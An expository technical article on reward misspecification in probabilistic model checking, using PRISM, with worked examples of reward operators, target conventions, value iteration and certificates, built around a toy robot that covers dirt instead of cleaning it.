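# Reward misspecification and what verified expected-reward properties guarantee

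## Probabilistic models, rewards and the designers' objective

Probabilistic model checking is a method for proving numerical statements about systems that behave partly at random, such as a wireless protocol that loses messages or a robot whose grip sometimes slips. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a formal statement about it, and a program called a model checker determines whether the statement is true of the model. Some statements concern the probability of an event, such as an airbag failing to deploy. Others concern an average, such as the mean time a protocol needs to deliver a packet or the mean energy a device uses over its lifetime. To state an average, the engineer first assigns numbers, called rewards, to parts of the model, and any proof about the average applies to those numbers.

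Reward misspecification is a difference between the written reward and the reward that would express what the designers want, where the difference can change how behaviors compare. A correct proof that the expected written reward exceeds some bound does not remove this difference, so the designers may learn little from the proof about the outcome they wanted. How much they learn depends on how the two rewards are related and which behaviors the proof covers.

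### Chains, decisions and policies

A Markov chain models a system that moves between states in discrete time steps, with fixed probabilities for the next state given the current one. A state contains everything the model records about the system at one moment. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives an example with three states. State 0 always leads to state 1. State 1 leads back to 0 with probability 0.7 and to 2 with probability 0.3. State 2 leads to 0 or back to itself, with probability 0.5 each. The probability of a sequence of steps is the product of their individual probabilities, so a run from state 0 begins 0, 1, 2, 0 with probability 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Because these probabilities depend only on the current state, a modeller who thinks that history matters, for example because a motor wears out, has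 to include the wear in the state. Continuous-time Markov chains use rates instead of these probabilities, so the delay before each transition is random and follows an exponential distribution.

Unlike a Markov chain, a Markov decision process (MDP) includes choices. An action is chosen in each state, and that action determines the probabilities of the next state. The running example of Forejt and colleagues is a system that tries to complete a task. After a routine action, "go", it can follow a safe procedure or a risky one, and the model assigns no probability to this choice. In one version of the example, the safe procedure completes the task with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1 and otherwise sends the system back to the start. The risky procedure completes the task or fails for good, with probability 0.5 each.

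What makes the choices in an MDP depends on the application. The manual of PRISM, a widely used model checker, describes them as "decisions to optimise, or an unknown scheduler / environment". If the choices belong to a controller that the designers are building, the designers can pick the behaviour they like best. They have to consider the worst case if the choices stand for an environment nobody controls or for parts of the system that the modeller left open. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a reader of a result has to know whose choices the model represents.

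A policy is a rule that chooses the action in each situation. (Forejt and colleagues say "adversary", and other authors say "strategy" or "scheduler".) In general, a policy may depend on the whole history of the run so far and may choose at random among the available actions. A policy that depends only on the current state is memoryless, and one that never randomises is deterministic. "Always follow the safe procedure" is both. The tutorial also has a policy that is neither. It takes the risky procedure with probability 0.4 and the safe one with probability 0.6 at the first decision, and takes the safe one at every later decision. Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain. Under this second policy, the first attempt is risky and fails with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This probability is undefined until a policy is fixed, so statements about an MDP give the smallest or largest value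 over a set of policies, or the value under one named policy.

### Reward structures

A reward structure assigns numbers, read as benefits or costs, to the states and transitions of a model. Forejt and colleagues define it as a pair of functions, one giving a non-negative number to each state and the other giving a non-negative number to each action in each state. In the task example, the reward structure assigns 1 to the starting state and 2 to the state in which the system decides. It assigns 1 to the action "go", 1 to the safe procedure, 4 to the risky procedure, and 0 to the two states in which the task is over.

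Those figures look like costs, and a sensible operator would want their total to be low. PRISM's manual page *Costs and rewards* uses the word "reward" for both costs and rewards, following the older literature on MDPs. Whether a high or low total is better depends only on the question the user asks. Each line of a reward structure assigns a number, or the result of a formula, to every state that meets a given condition. A state that meets several conditions receives the sum, and a state that meets none receives no reward.

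A model can have several reward structures, which properties refer to by name. In the manual's example, "total_time" assigns a reward of 1 to every state, and "num_failures" assigns 1 to every transition labelled "fail". Reward structures don't change the transitions, so an MDP has the same policies and runs under either structure, and only the rewards for each run can differ.

The specified reward is the reward structure written into the model or used in training. The true reward is the reward that would express what the designers want, if such a reward exists. Often nobody has written it down, which is part of what makes the subject difficult. The reward gap is the specified reward minus the true reward, taken at a state, at a transition, or in expectation under a policy.

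### What a model checker takes in and returns

*Quantitative analysis with the probabilistic model checker PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2005) describes a tool that takes a probabilistic model and a property as inputs. PRISM first reads the model description and builds the set of states that the system can reach from its starting point. It then reads the property and runs the matching algorithms, which combine searches of the transition graph with numerical solution of equations. The output is true or false if the property contains a bound, and a number otherwise.

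PRISM writes the operator for reward properties as R. The query `R{"num_failures"}=? [ C<=10 ]` returns the expected number of failures up to time 10. If a bound replaces the question mark, as in `R{"num_failures"}<=2 [ C<=10 ]`, the result is true or false. The part in square brackets specifies which reward is averaged. It can be the reward accumulated over a period, as here, the reward accumulated up to a target, or the reward at one instant. For an MDP, the user can ask for the minimum or maximum expected reward over policies. A property with a bound is true only if the bound holds under every policy in the class considered, usually all policies.

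An expected-reward property is a statement that the mean of a reward quantity, over all random runs of the model, meets a bound. Once a model checker has established the property, it is a verified bound, which holds for a given model, reward structure and set of policies. A verified bound that holds under every policy in the model is an all-policy bound.

A simulation samples some runs and estimates an average from them, whereas a model checker accounts for every run, including rare ones, and can find the best and worst cases over all schedulings. The drawback, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, is that the number of states grows explosively as a system gains components. They gave about 10 billion states as feasible for continuous-time chains in PRISM in 2005, and more for the other kinds of model.

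### How rewards entered the logic

Kwiatkowska and colleagues trace the theory to Hart, Sharir and Pnueli and date the first algorithms to the mid-1980s. The property language came from temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements such as "the system always eventually acknowledges a request". Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, adds an operator that bounds the probability that a run satisfies such a statement. A designer can use PCTL to specify that two sensors fail together with probability below 0.05, but not to specify the total reward or penalty of a run.

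In 2003, Andova, Hermanns and Katoen extended PCTL with constraints on accumulated and expected reward for discrete-time Markov chains. Luca de Alfaro had already treated reward properties for MDPs in his doctoral thesis, and Forejt and colleagues refer readers to it for logics more expressive than the one in PRISM.

The software followed closely. Work on PRISM began at the University of Birmingham in 1998, and the first public release came in September 2001. PRISM's change log does not list rewards among the new features of version 2.0 (March 2004), but its entries for October 2004 record partial support in development versions. All three kinds of model supported reward accumulated up to a target, and continuous-time chains also supported reward at an instant, up to a time limit and in the long run. In their retrospective, *PRISM*, the tool's developers Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024)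 place cost and reward models under versions 2.0 and 3.0 (2006) together. They also count twelve kinds of probabilistic model in the present tool and more than 850 related papers, so the reward operator is now a standard tool.

### Three questions

When a model checker reports "the expected reward is at least 0.9: true", it shows only that the model satisfies the property. It does not show that the model matches the world or that the reward matches what the designers want, though a reader may take the result to establish all three.

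Whoever builds the model, by hand or by extracting it from program code, is responsible for making it match the world before any analysis starts. Software can catch some mechanical errors. For example, PRISM has checked since 2004 that the probabilities in a model sum to one. But a model that gives a robot arm a one-in-ten chance of dropping an object passes that check even if the real arm drops one in five. Newer kinds of model don't require exact probabilities. In the 2024 retrospective, Kwiatkowska and colleagues show a small robot whose transition probabilities are known only to within a margin. They choose a policy that does best in the worst case within that margin, which guarantees a lower limit on its performance, provided the modeller is right that the true probabilities lie within the margin.

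Rewards have no equivalent of the check that probabilities sum to one. Any assignment of non-negative numbers is a valid reward structure, so a program can't detect a wrong one by looking for contradictions.

In the task example, Forejt and colleagues ask for the minimum expected reward (here a cost) accumulated until the task ends in success or failure, and the answer is 8. The risky procedure attains this minimum, with a cost of 1 + 1 to get through the start, 2 in the deciding state and 4 for the procedure, after which the run ends whether or not it succeeded. Under the policy that always follows the safe procedure, each attempt costs 5 and the system has to start again with probability 0.6, so the expected cost is 5 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5. But the safe policy completes the task with probability 0.75, the highest that any policy achieves in this model, while the risky one completes it with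 probability 0.5. The tutorial uses these figures only to illustrate the algorithms, and they correctly answer the questions asked. The reward structure adds no cost for failure, so a designer who wanted the task done and took the policy with the lowest expected cost to be the best one would have chosen a system that fails half the time, and rerunning the model checker would not have revealed the problem.

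### A robot that cleans or covers

In a smaller example that isolates the question about the reward, a robot starts in a state called "dirty", with dirt on the floor in front of it, and has two actions. The action "clean" leads to "binned" with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the robot in "dirty", where it may choose again. The action "cover" leads to "covered" with probability 1. The robot never leaves "binned" or "covered". Since an MDP must offer at least one action in every state, each of these has a single action that leads back to itself.

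The specified reward comes from a sensor that registers whether any dirt is in view. It is 1 in "binned" and 1 in "covered", because the sensor cannot distinguish a clean floor from a rug with dirt under it. The true reward is 1 in "binned" only. Both rewards are 0 in "dirty", and neither attaches anything to the actions. In PRISM's language the whole example looks like this:

```
mdp

module robot
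  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = dirty, 1 = binned, 2 = covered
  [clean] s=0 -> 0.5 : (s'=1) + 0.5 : (s'=0);
  [cover] s=0 -> 1 : (s'=2);
  [stay]  s>0 -> 1 : (s'=s);
endmodule

rewards "specified"
  s>0 : 1;
endrewards

rewards "true_reward"
  s=1 : 1;
endrewards
```

The two reward structures differ only in their condition, `s>0` in one and `s=1` in the other, and PRISM accepts both. The example assumes that the model matches the world, so "clean" in fact succeeds half the time. It also assumes a true reward, which is rarely available in such a simple form in practice. The model has only three states, so every expected value can be calculated by hand. The kind of expected-reward property the designers write determines whether a run that ends in "covered" collects the sensor's reward of 1 once, at every step from then on, or not at all.

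## What reachability, cumulative and instantaneous reward properties state

PRISM's three main kinds of reward property differ in the formula that turns the rewards along a run into one number.

### The formulas

A run passes through states s(0), s(1), s(2) and so on. In step i it earns the reward r(i), which is the reward of state s(i) plus the reward of the transition from s(i) to s(i+1). N is the first step at which the run is in a target state, and E is the mean over all runs.

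| Property | PRISM notation | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability reward | `R=? [ F target ]` | E[ r(0) + r(1) + … + r(N−1) ] | Mean reward collected before the run first enters the target |
| Cumulative reward | `R=? [ C<=k ]` | E[ r(0) + r(1) + … + r(k−1) ] | Mean reward collected in the first k steps |
| Instantaneous reward | `R=? [ I=k ]` | E[ state reward of s(k) ] | Mean reward of the state occupied after k steps |

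These readings follow the *Reward-based properties* page of the PRISM manual, which describes each operator informally. *Stochastic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2007) gives the precise definitions for Markov chains.

Steps count from 0, so `C<=3` covers steps 0, 1 and 2. The sum excludes the reward of the state reached after three steps, which is the reward used by `I=3`. Instantaneous properties ignore transition rewards, so `I=k` gives 0 for every k if a reward structure assigns rewards only to transitions.

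In a continuous-time Markov chain, a state's reward is a rate when computing accumulated reward, so a run that spends 1.5 time units in a state with reward 2 collects 3 there. For an instantaneous property, the reward can be any quantity of interest, such as queue length. The same line in a reward structure can therefore mean "requests waiting" under `I=t` and "requests waiting, accumulated over time" under `C<=t`.

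The target after `F` is usually a set of states, but PRISM also accepts some temporal formulas in its place. The query `R=? [ F (goal=1 & F goal=2) ]` gives the expected reward accumulated until the run has visited goal 1 and then goal 2. The query `Rmin=? [ loc!=4 U loc=1 ]` gives the minimum expected reward accumulated until the run reaches location 1 without having passed through location 4. These formulas must be co-safe, meaning that any run that satisfies one does so within finitely many steps, and no later step can undo this.

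By default, PRISM uses the first reward structure in the model file. In the robot's file that is "specified", and moving the "true_reward" block above it would change the answer to every query that does not name a reward structure. PRISM also evaluates a property at the model's initial state unless a filter selects other states. According to the FAQ in PRISM's manual, older versions reported whether a property was true in all states, so an old result of "true" applies to more states than a new one does.

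### The robot under the specified reward

PRISM can evaluate one of the robot's policies at a time if the user removes the other action from the model. Deleting the `[cover]` line leaves only the policy that always cleans, and deleting the `[clean]` line leaves only the one that always covers. The minimum and maximum over policies are then equal, so the user can query either.

A robot that always cleans is still in "dirty" after i steps with probability 0.5^i. The specified reward is 1 whenever the sensor reads clear, so the expected reward at each step is the probability of a clear reading, which is 0 at step 0, 0.5 at step 1, 0.75 at step 2 and 0.875 at step 3. `C<=3` sums the expected rewards at steps 0 to 2, which gives 0 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, and `I=3` is the expected reward at step 3, which is 0.875. If the robot instead covers the dirt immediately, its rewards at the same four steps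 are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so `C<=3` gives 2 and `I=3` gives 1.

Covering scores higher than always cleaning on both the cumulative and the instantaneous reward property. Over k steps, covering collects k − 1 and always cleaning collects k − 2 + 0.5^(k−1). The difference is 0 for k = 1, 0.75 for k = 3 and close to 1 for large k. The instantaneous reward at step k is higher for covering by 0.5^k, which is 0.125 at k = 3 and less than 0.001 at k = 10. Designers who read the sensor only after ten steps would therefore find the two policies almost equal, even though covering's total over those steps is higher by about one unit.

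The designers might instead want to know how long the robot takes. For this they need a reward structure that counts steps:

```
rewards "steps"
  true : 1;
endrewards
```

The query `R{"steps"}=? [ F s>0 ]` then returns the expected number of steps until the sensor reads clear. Each attempt at cleaning succeeds with probability 0.5, so the mean for always cleaning is 1 / 0.5 = 2, compared with 1 for covering. A lower value is better here, so covering again scores better. The query counts steps instead of using the sensor's reward, but its target `s>0` still depends on the sensor and is true in "covered" as well as in "binned".

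Combining the sensor's reward with the same target, as in `R{"specified"}=? [ F s>0 ]`, gives 0 for both policies. Only the states "binned" and "covered" carry reward, and PRISM stops adding reward just before the run enters either state.

PRISM can also average over runs without a target or a time limit. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (2025), a paper on games with random transitions, defines the total reward of a run as the sum of its rewards over all steps, the average reward as the limit of the mean reward per step, and the discounted reward as a sum in which the reward of step i has weight γ^i, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. PRISM writes total reward as an unbounded `C`. The robot's total reward is infinite under either policy, because it collects 1 at every step forever once the sensor reads clear, so this measure cannot distinguish the policies. The long-run average, written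 `S`, is 1 for both, since a delay at the start does not affect the limit. PRISM supports `S` only for Markov chains, so the user has to fix a policy first. Discounting keeps the total finite and gives early steps more weight. With a factor of 0.9, the discounted reward is 9 for covering and about 8.18 for always cleaning. With a factor of 0.5, the values are 1 and about 0.67.

PRISM added discounted rewards only recently, in version 4.11 (October 2026), along with full support for total reward. Susu (2010) had asked about discounting on the user forum in *Discounted rewards and infinite time horizon in PRISM*, and Dave Parker, one of PRISM's developers, replied that PRISM did not implement it. In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues left discounted rewards out of their property language because they found them less useful for the systems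 they studied than for economics.

### Target states and negative rewards

Authors differ on whether the target state's own reward counts. PRISM excludes it, as do Chen and colleagues. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum that includes the first target state. Both formulas give the same result when the target has reward 0, as in many models, but they give different results in the robot's model. There, the property `R{"specified"}>=0.9 [ F s>0 ]` is false in PRISM, where the expected reward is 0, but true under the 2025 paper's formula, because every run collects exactly 1 on entering "binned" or "covered".

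The natural place for a success reward is the target state, but PRISM's formula leaves out that state's reward. Hartmanns and Modderman (2026) avoid this problem in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* by attaching rewards only to transitions, so the reward for the last step into the goal always counts. PRISM also counts the last transition, but a reward on the action "clean" would be added for every attempt, even failed ones. A modeller who wants to reward success once can add another state after "binned" and make that state the target.

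PRISM requires non-negative rewards for every property except instantaneous reward. If a run could earn 1, then −1, then 1, and so on forever, its running total would alternate between 1 and 0 and have no limit. With non-negative rewards, the total is always either a finite number or infinity. Hartmanns and Modderman's definition for Markov chains, however, permits any real number as a reward.

Users run into the ban on negative rewards when they want to express a penalty. In another PRISM forum thread, *Rewards & Properties Expressions*, Sarwar (2024) wanted to give acceleration a negative reward in a path-planning model for an autonomous vehicle. Parker advised him to model it as a positive cost and ask for the minimum. That works when the whole reward structure is a cost, but it does not directly express a trade-off between progress and acceleration in one sum.

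Adding a constant to every reward until none is negative is harmless for `C<=k`, because every run gains k times the constant. It can distort a reachability reward, because the gain depends on how long the run takes. If the designers add 1 to the specified reward in every state of the robot's model, the value of `F s>0` changes from 0 for both policies to 2 for always cleaning and 1 for covering. If the reward is read as a benefit, the shifted version favours always cleaning only because it takes longer.

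### Runs that never reach the target

Conventions differ more on runs that never reach the target, for which the number N in the reachability formula does not exist. In one example Markov chain, the start state has reward 5, and the target and a trap state both have reward 0. A run moves from the start state to the target with probability 0.9 and to the trap, which it never leaves, with probability 0.1. The expected reward until the target is infinite, 5 or 4.5, depending on the convention.

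PRISM returns infinity. It assigns infinite reward to any run that misses the target, so the mean is infinite whenever such runs have positive probability. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this convention as standard in the literature and in tool competitions. According to the FAQ in PRISM's manual, the developers chose it when they designed the property language. They reasoned that a run that never reaches its goal usually keeps accumulating reward, as it does when the reward measures time. This reasoning fails in the example because the trap has reward 0, but PRISM still applies the rule. Susu noticed that an unreachable target gave an infinite result even when every reward was 0, and Parker confirmed that this was the definition.

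The value 5 comes from counting all the reward a run collects, whether or not it reaches the goal. Every run collects 5 in the start state and nothing afterwards. *Reward estimation for MDPs* describes how PLASMA Lab, which estimates rewards from simulated runs, follows this convention. If a run does not satisfy the property, PLASMA Lab adds up the rewards to the end of that run, and its documentation warns that PRISM behaves differently. PLASMA Lab separately tests whether the probability of satisfying the property exceeds a threshold and shows the result in green or red. A user can therefore see a finite reward next to a sign that many runs failed.

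Hartmanns and Modderman assign reward 0 to a run that misses the goal, even if it collected reward on the way. If nine runs in ten reach the goal with reward 5 and the rest miss it, the expected reward is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

Chen and colleagues include all three conventions in their property language, each for a different purpose. They use infinity when minimising the time an algorithm takes to finish, since an algorithm that never finishes should not look fast. They use 0 when the reward is an incentive that designers want to maximise, so that a run gains nothing by continuing without finishing. They count everything collected when the reward measures resource consumption, because a system uses energy whether or not it completes its task. PRISM-games, the extension of PRISM for models with several players, lets the user choose by writing `F`, `F0` or `Fc`.

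A convention that doesn't suit the purpose of the analysis can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose the trap probability in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.5. With reward 0 for failed runs, the expected value falls from 4.5 to 2.5, so if lower values are better, the less reliable system looks better. If every collected reward counts, the value stays at 5 despite the loss of reliability. Under PRISM's convention, the value is infinite for any nonzero trap probability, even one in a billion, so it cannot rank systems that all have some chance of failure.

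PRISM's convention suits upper bounds on a quantity to be minimised. A verified upper bound of 9.5 on the expected time to reach a target also proves that the run reaches the target with probability 1, because the expected time would otherwise be infinite. With a lower bound on a quantity to be maximised, a policy can satisfy the bound by never reaching the target. Suppose the designers want the robot to bin the dirt and check `R{"specified"}>=0.9 [ F s=1 ]` for each policy separately. The property is true for the covering policy, which hides the dirt, because the robot never reaches "binned" and its expected reward is infinite by definition. It is false for the policy of always cleaning, which removes the dirt, because the robot reaches "binned" with certainty and collects no reward before it arrives.

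The FAQ recommends a second query, `P=? [ F "end" ]`, which returns the probability of reaching the target and shows whether an infinite reward comes from runs that miss it. It also states that, for MDPs, the maximum expected reward is finite exactly when every policy reaches the target with probability 1, and the minimum is finite exactly when some policy does. But a policy can reach the target with probability 1 and still have an infinite expected reward. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) describes such a policy, which uses unlimited memory to collect larger and larger rewards with probabilities that shrink too slowly for the expected reward to be finite.

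That paper studies another quantity, the mean over only those runs that reach the goal. In the example it is 4.5 / 0.9 = 5, the same as when every collected reward counts, but only because the trap has reward 0. If the trap had reward 1 per step, the expected total over all runs would be infinite, while the conditional mean would still be 5. The conditional mean can be useful for estimating, for example, how much energy a successful mission takes. It doesn't measure how often missions succeed, so a designer has to query that probability as well.

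### The property as part of the specification

The target and time bound of a reward property can be misspecified too, although designers usually look for the mistake in the reward structure. In the task example from the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues, the minimum expected cost of 8 is for reaching "success or failure". If the target were "success" alone, the expected cost would be infinite under every policy, because no policy succeeds with probability above 0.75 and PRISM treats the cost as infinite when the probability of reaching the target is below 1. Including failure in the target makes the cost finite, so an optimiser can use it, but it also counts a failed run as finished, which is why the risky procedure looked best.

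The robot shows the same dependence, but here the narrower target works. With `F s>0`, the expected number of steps is 2 for always cleaning and 1 for covering. With `F s=1`, it is still 2 for always cleaning but infinite for covering. Changing one condition in the property reverses the ranking without changing the model or the reward structure. The narrower target requires a model that distinguishes "binned" from "covered", which the robot's own sensor cannot do.

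Sarwar also wanted to count the time steps before his vehicle entered a critical state, but saw rewards only at the first and last states. Parker pointed out that he had attached the reward to `[]`, which in PRISM covers only transitions without an action label, so steps taken by labelled actions would not be counted. Sarwar's count of lane changes, for which he had used total reward, was infinite. Parker explained that some policy changed lanes forever in a loop, and suggested accumulating the reward up to an end state if the model had one. The infinite result at least alerted Sarwar to a problem. Omitted steps are harder to notice, because the resulting count could be finite and plausible.

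The choice between a cumulative and an instantaneous reward property matters most when the system changes quickly. PRISM's manual illustrates both with a disk-drive controller that queues incoming requests and loses any that arrive when the queue is full. One reward structure assigns 1 to each lost request, and `R=? [ C<=15.5 ]` returns the expected number of losses within 15.5 time units. Another assigns each state its queue length, and `R<4.4 [ I=100 ]` is true if the expected length at time 100 is below 4.4.

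Suppose a burst of 20 requests reaches such a controller every ten steps, the queue has room for five, and the disk serves one request per step. Each burst arrives when the queue is empty, so five requests fill it and the other 15 are lost. The queue then holds 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 requests and stays empty for five steps until the next burst. Its length is within the bound of 4.4 at nine instants out of ten, and is 0 just before each burst. Over 100 steps, the controller loses 150 of 200 requests. More readings of the queue would not reveal these losses, because lost requests never enter it and its average length is only 1.5. To find the losses, the designers have to assign a reward to each lost request and accumulate it over the whole period.

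## How a model checker computes and certifies an expected reward

The PRISM query `R{"steps"}max=? [ F s>0 ]` returns the greatest expected number of steps, over all policies, until the robot's sensor reads clear. The answer is 2, which the robot reaches by always cleaning. A large model has too many policies to compare one by one, so a model checker searches the transition graph for states with an infinite value, then solves one equation for each remaining state.

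### Finding the infinite values

Under PRISM's convention, the maximum expected reward from a state is finite only if every policy reaches the target from that state with probability 1. Forejt and colleagues describe a two-stage search for such states.

The first stage starts with the set of target states and repeatedly adds any state in which every action has at least one possible successor in the set, until the set stops growing. From any state left outside, a policy can avoid the target forever by always choosing an action that stays outside. The second stage repeatedly removes any state in which some action might lead out of the set, until nothing changes. From the states that remain, every policy reaches the target with probability 1.

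In the robot's model, the search starts with "binned" and "covered". It adds "dirty", because "clean" can lead to "binned" and "cover" leads to "covered". The second stage removes nothing, so every value is finite. If the robot had a third action, "wait", that left it in "dirty", the first stage would not add "dirty", and the greatest expected number of steps would be infinite. Both stages depend only on which transitions are possible, so they involve no rounding.

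### One equation for each state

In a Markov chain, the expected reward from a target state is 0. From any other state, it is the reward of the current step plus the average of the successors' expected rewards, weighted by their probabilities. For the robot that always cleans, the expected number of steps x from "dirty" satisfies x = 1 + 0.5x + 0.5 × 0, so x = 2. A larger chain gives a system of linear equations, which a program can solve by elimination. Hartmanns and Modderman use an equivalent formula that multiplies each transition's reward by the expected number of times a run takes it, then adds the results. The robot makes two attempts on average, each counting as one step, so this formula also gives 2.

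In an MDP the equation for each state includes a choice of action. For the greatest expected reward, the equation for a non-target state s is

x(s) = r(s) + max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) ]

where r(s) and r(s, a) are the state and action rewards, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all successors s′. These are the Bellman equations, and for the least expected reward "min" replaces "max". For the robot, the equation at "dirty" is x = 1 + max(0.5x, 0), with solution 2. In the tutorial's task example, let a be the least expected cost from the start and b the least expected cost from the deciding state. Then a = 2 + b and b = 2 + min(4, 1 + 0.6a). The solution is a = 8 and b = 6, because the risky procedure contributes 4 and the safe one would contribute 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.8.

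The equations for a minimum can have several solutions if the model contains a zero-cost loop. Suppose the robot can wait in "dirty" at zero cost, and cleaning and covering cost 1 each. The equation becomes x = min(1 + 0.5x, 1, x), and every number from 0 to 1 satisfies it. The correct value is 1, because a robot that waits forever never reaches the target and has infinite cost by convention. A model checker therefore has to merge such loops into single states before it solves the equations. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) note in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that such loops are rare in case studies, where rewards often measure time, but that a sound tool must still merge them.

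Policy iteration solves the equations exactly. It starts with any memoryless deterministic policy, solves the linear equations of the resulting chain, and then changes the action wherever another one gives a better value. If the robot's initial policy is to cover, its value is 1. Cleaning once and then covering would give 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the algorithm switches to cleaning, solves again and gets 2. No further change improves the value. The algorithm must end because a finite MDP has finitely many memoryless deterministic policies. Linear programming is another exact method, but Forejt and colleagues found that it did not scale to the model sizes common in verification.

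Properties with a step bound are simpler. For `C<=k`, the program computes the best expected reward with one step left, then with two, and so on, finishing after k rounds. For the sensor's reward in `C<=3`, the greatest value from "dirty" is 0 with one step left, 1 with two and 2 with three. The best action may depend on how many steps are left, so the program must record one action per state and round.

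### Value iteration and its stopping rule

Exact fractions can grow very long during a calculation, so most probabilistic model checkers use floating-point numbers and some form of value iteration. The basic form starts with a value of 0 for every state. In each round, the program inserts the current values into the right-hand side of the Bellman equations to get the new values. After n rounds, each state's value is the greatest expected reward that can be collected in the first n steps from that state. The second column of the table shows these values for the robot.

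| Round | From 0 | Change | From 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 0.0625 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 1.96875 | 0.03125 | 2.125 |
| 7 | 1.984375 | 0.015625 | 2.0625 |

The values approach 2 without reaching it, so the program usually stops when the largest change in a round falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the iteration stops after round 5 at 1.9375. If the designers check `R{"steps"}<=1.95 [ F s>0 ]`, the program compares 1.9375 with 1.95 and returns true, although a robot that always cleans needs 2 steps on average.

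The error here is only 0.0625, but it can be far larger than the threshold if the iteration converges slowly. Suppose cleaning succeeds once in a million attempts, so the true value is 1,000,000. Hartmanns and Kaminski give 10⁻⁶ as the default threshold in most tools. With that threshold on the relative change, the iteration would stop after about 693,000 rounds, at a value near 500,000. Forejt and colleagues show a smaller error when computing the highest probability of success in the task example. With a threshold of 0.001, their iteration stops at 0.74849, which is 0.00151 below the true value of 0.75.

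Tool developers kept this rule because the true error stayed below the threshold in most case studies. According to Hartmanns and Kaminski, researchers first demonstrated the problem on constructed examples and later found it in benchmarks and real case studies.

Basic value iteration does guarantee a lower bound. Rewards are non-negative and the iteration starts from 0, so, apart from rounding, the values never exceed the true ones. They can therefore prove that an expected reward is at least some number, or refute a claim that it is at most some number. For example, the robot's value passes 1.95 in round 6, which refutes the property above. Basic value iteration cannot prove an upper bound, such as a limit on expected cost or time, however many rounds it runs.

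### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration adds a second sequence that starts above the true values and moves down. In the last column of the table, this sequence starts at 10. After seven rounds, the true value must lie between 1.984375 and 2.0625, and the program can stop once this interval is as narrow as the user requires. For probabilities, the second sequence can always start at 1, but expected rewards have no fixed upper bound, so the program must first compute one from the model. Hartmanns and Kaminski report that these computed bounds are often very high in practice, so many rounds are needed.

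*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) obtains an upper bound without a starting guess. For a Markov chain that reaches the target with probability 1, it splits the expected reward into what a run collects in the first k steps and what it collects later. For each non-target state, it divides the expected reward over k steps from that state by the probability of reaching the target within those steps. Multiplying the smallest and largest of these ratios by the probability that the run is still going after k steps gives a lower and an upper bound on the later reward.

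For the robot that always cleans, the bounds meet after one step. The first step counts 1, the robot is still in "dirty" with probability 0.5, and the only ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so both bounds are 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The task example under the safe policy has two non-target states. With k = 2, the ratios are 12.5 from the start and 10.5 from the deciding state. The bounds on the cost from the start are then 11.3 and 12.5, and the true cost is 12.5. With k = 4, the lower bound rises to 11.78 because a run is less likely to still be going after four steps than after two.

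Optimistic value iteration, the method of Hartmanns and Kaminski, runs basic value iteration until it stops, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result. If no value rises after one more round, the guess is a correct upper bound. For example, if iteration stops at 1.9375, a guess of 2.0375 gives 1 + 0.5 × 2.0375 = 2.01875, which is lower than the guess. This proves that the value lies between 1.9375 and 2.0375. A guess of 1.9875 gives 1.99375, which is higher, so the program rejects it, resumes value iteration from below with a smaller stopping threshold, and guesses again. The method can need many attempts on difficult models, but *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes it as more efficient in practice than fixing upper bounds in advance, and uses it to handle models with uncertain probabilities.

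### Certificates

The test in optimistic value iteration doesn't depend on where the guess came from, so a separate program can apply it to the output of any solver, including one with bugs. Certificates are based on the same idea. A certificate is data output with a verification result that lets a simpler program check the result independently. Chatterjee and colleagues developed certificates for upper and lower bounds on both the greatest and the least expected reward, and showed that they work for every finite MDP.

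A certificate for an upper bound on the greatest expected reward assigns two numbers to each state, a claimed bound x(s) and a rank r(s). The checker tests three conditions:

1. Inserting the claimed bounds into the right-hand side of the Bellman equations gives no state a value above its claimed bound.
2. For every action in a non-target state s, some possible successor has a rank of at most r(s) − 1. (A state with infinite rank satisfies this automatically.)
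3. Every state with a finite claimed bound has a finite rank.

The first condition is enough to bound a run's total reward, but PRISM's convention also makes the value infinite if a run can miss the target. Finite ranks rule this out. If a state has finite rank, every action the policy can choose there has a successor closer to the target, so the run has a positive probability of reaching the target. If every state the run can enter has finite rank, a run in a finite model reaches the target with probability 1.

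The Markov chain with a trap from the previous section shows why the ranks are necessary. The reward at the start is 5. Claimed bounds of 5 at the start and 0 in the trap satisfy the first condition, although the true value is infinite in both states. The trap leads only to itself, so its rank would have to be at least one higher than itself. The rank must therefore be infinite, so the claimed bound of 0 violates the third condition.

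A reader can check the robot's value of 2 by hand. The certificate has x = 2 and rank 1 in "dirty", and x = 0 and rank 0 in "binned" and "covered".

- For "clean", the right-hand side is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, and for "cover" it is 1 + 0 = 1. The larger is 2, which does not exceed the claimed bound of 2.
- "Clean" can lead to "binned" and "cover" leads to "covered", both of rank 0, which is one less than the rank of "dirty".
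- All the claimed bounds and all the ranks are finite.

So no policy takes more than 2 steps on average. A claimed bound of 1.95 fails the check because cleaning gives 1 + 0.5 × 1.95 = 1.975, which is more than 1.95. A bound of 2.5 is correct but loose, and it passes because cleaning gives 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25, which is less than 2.5.

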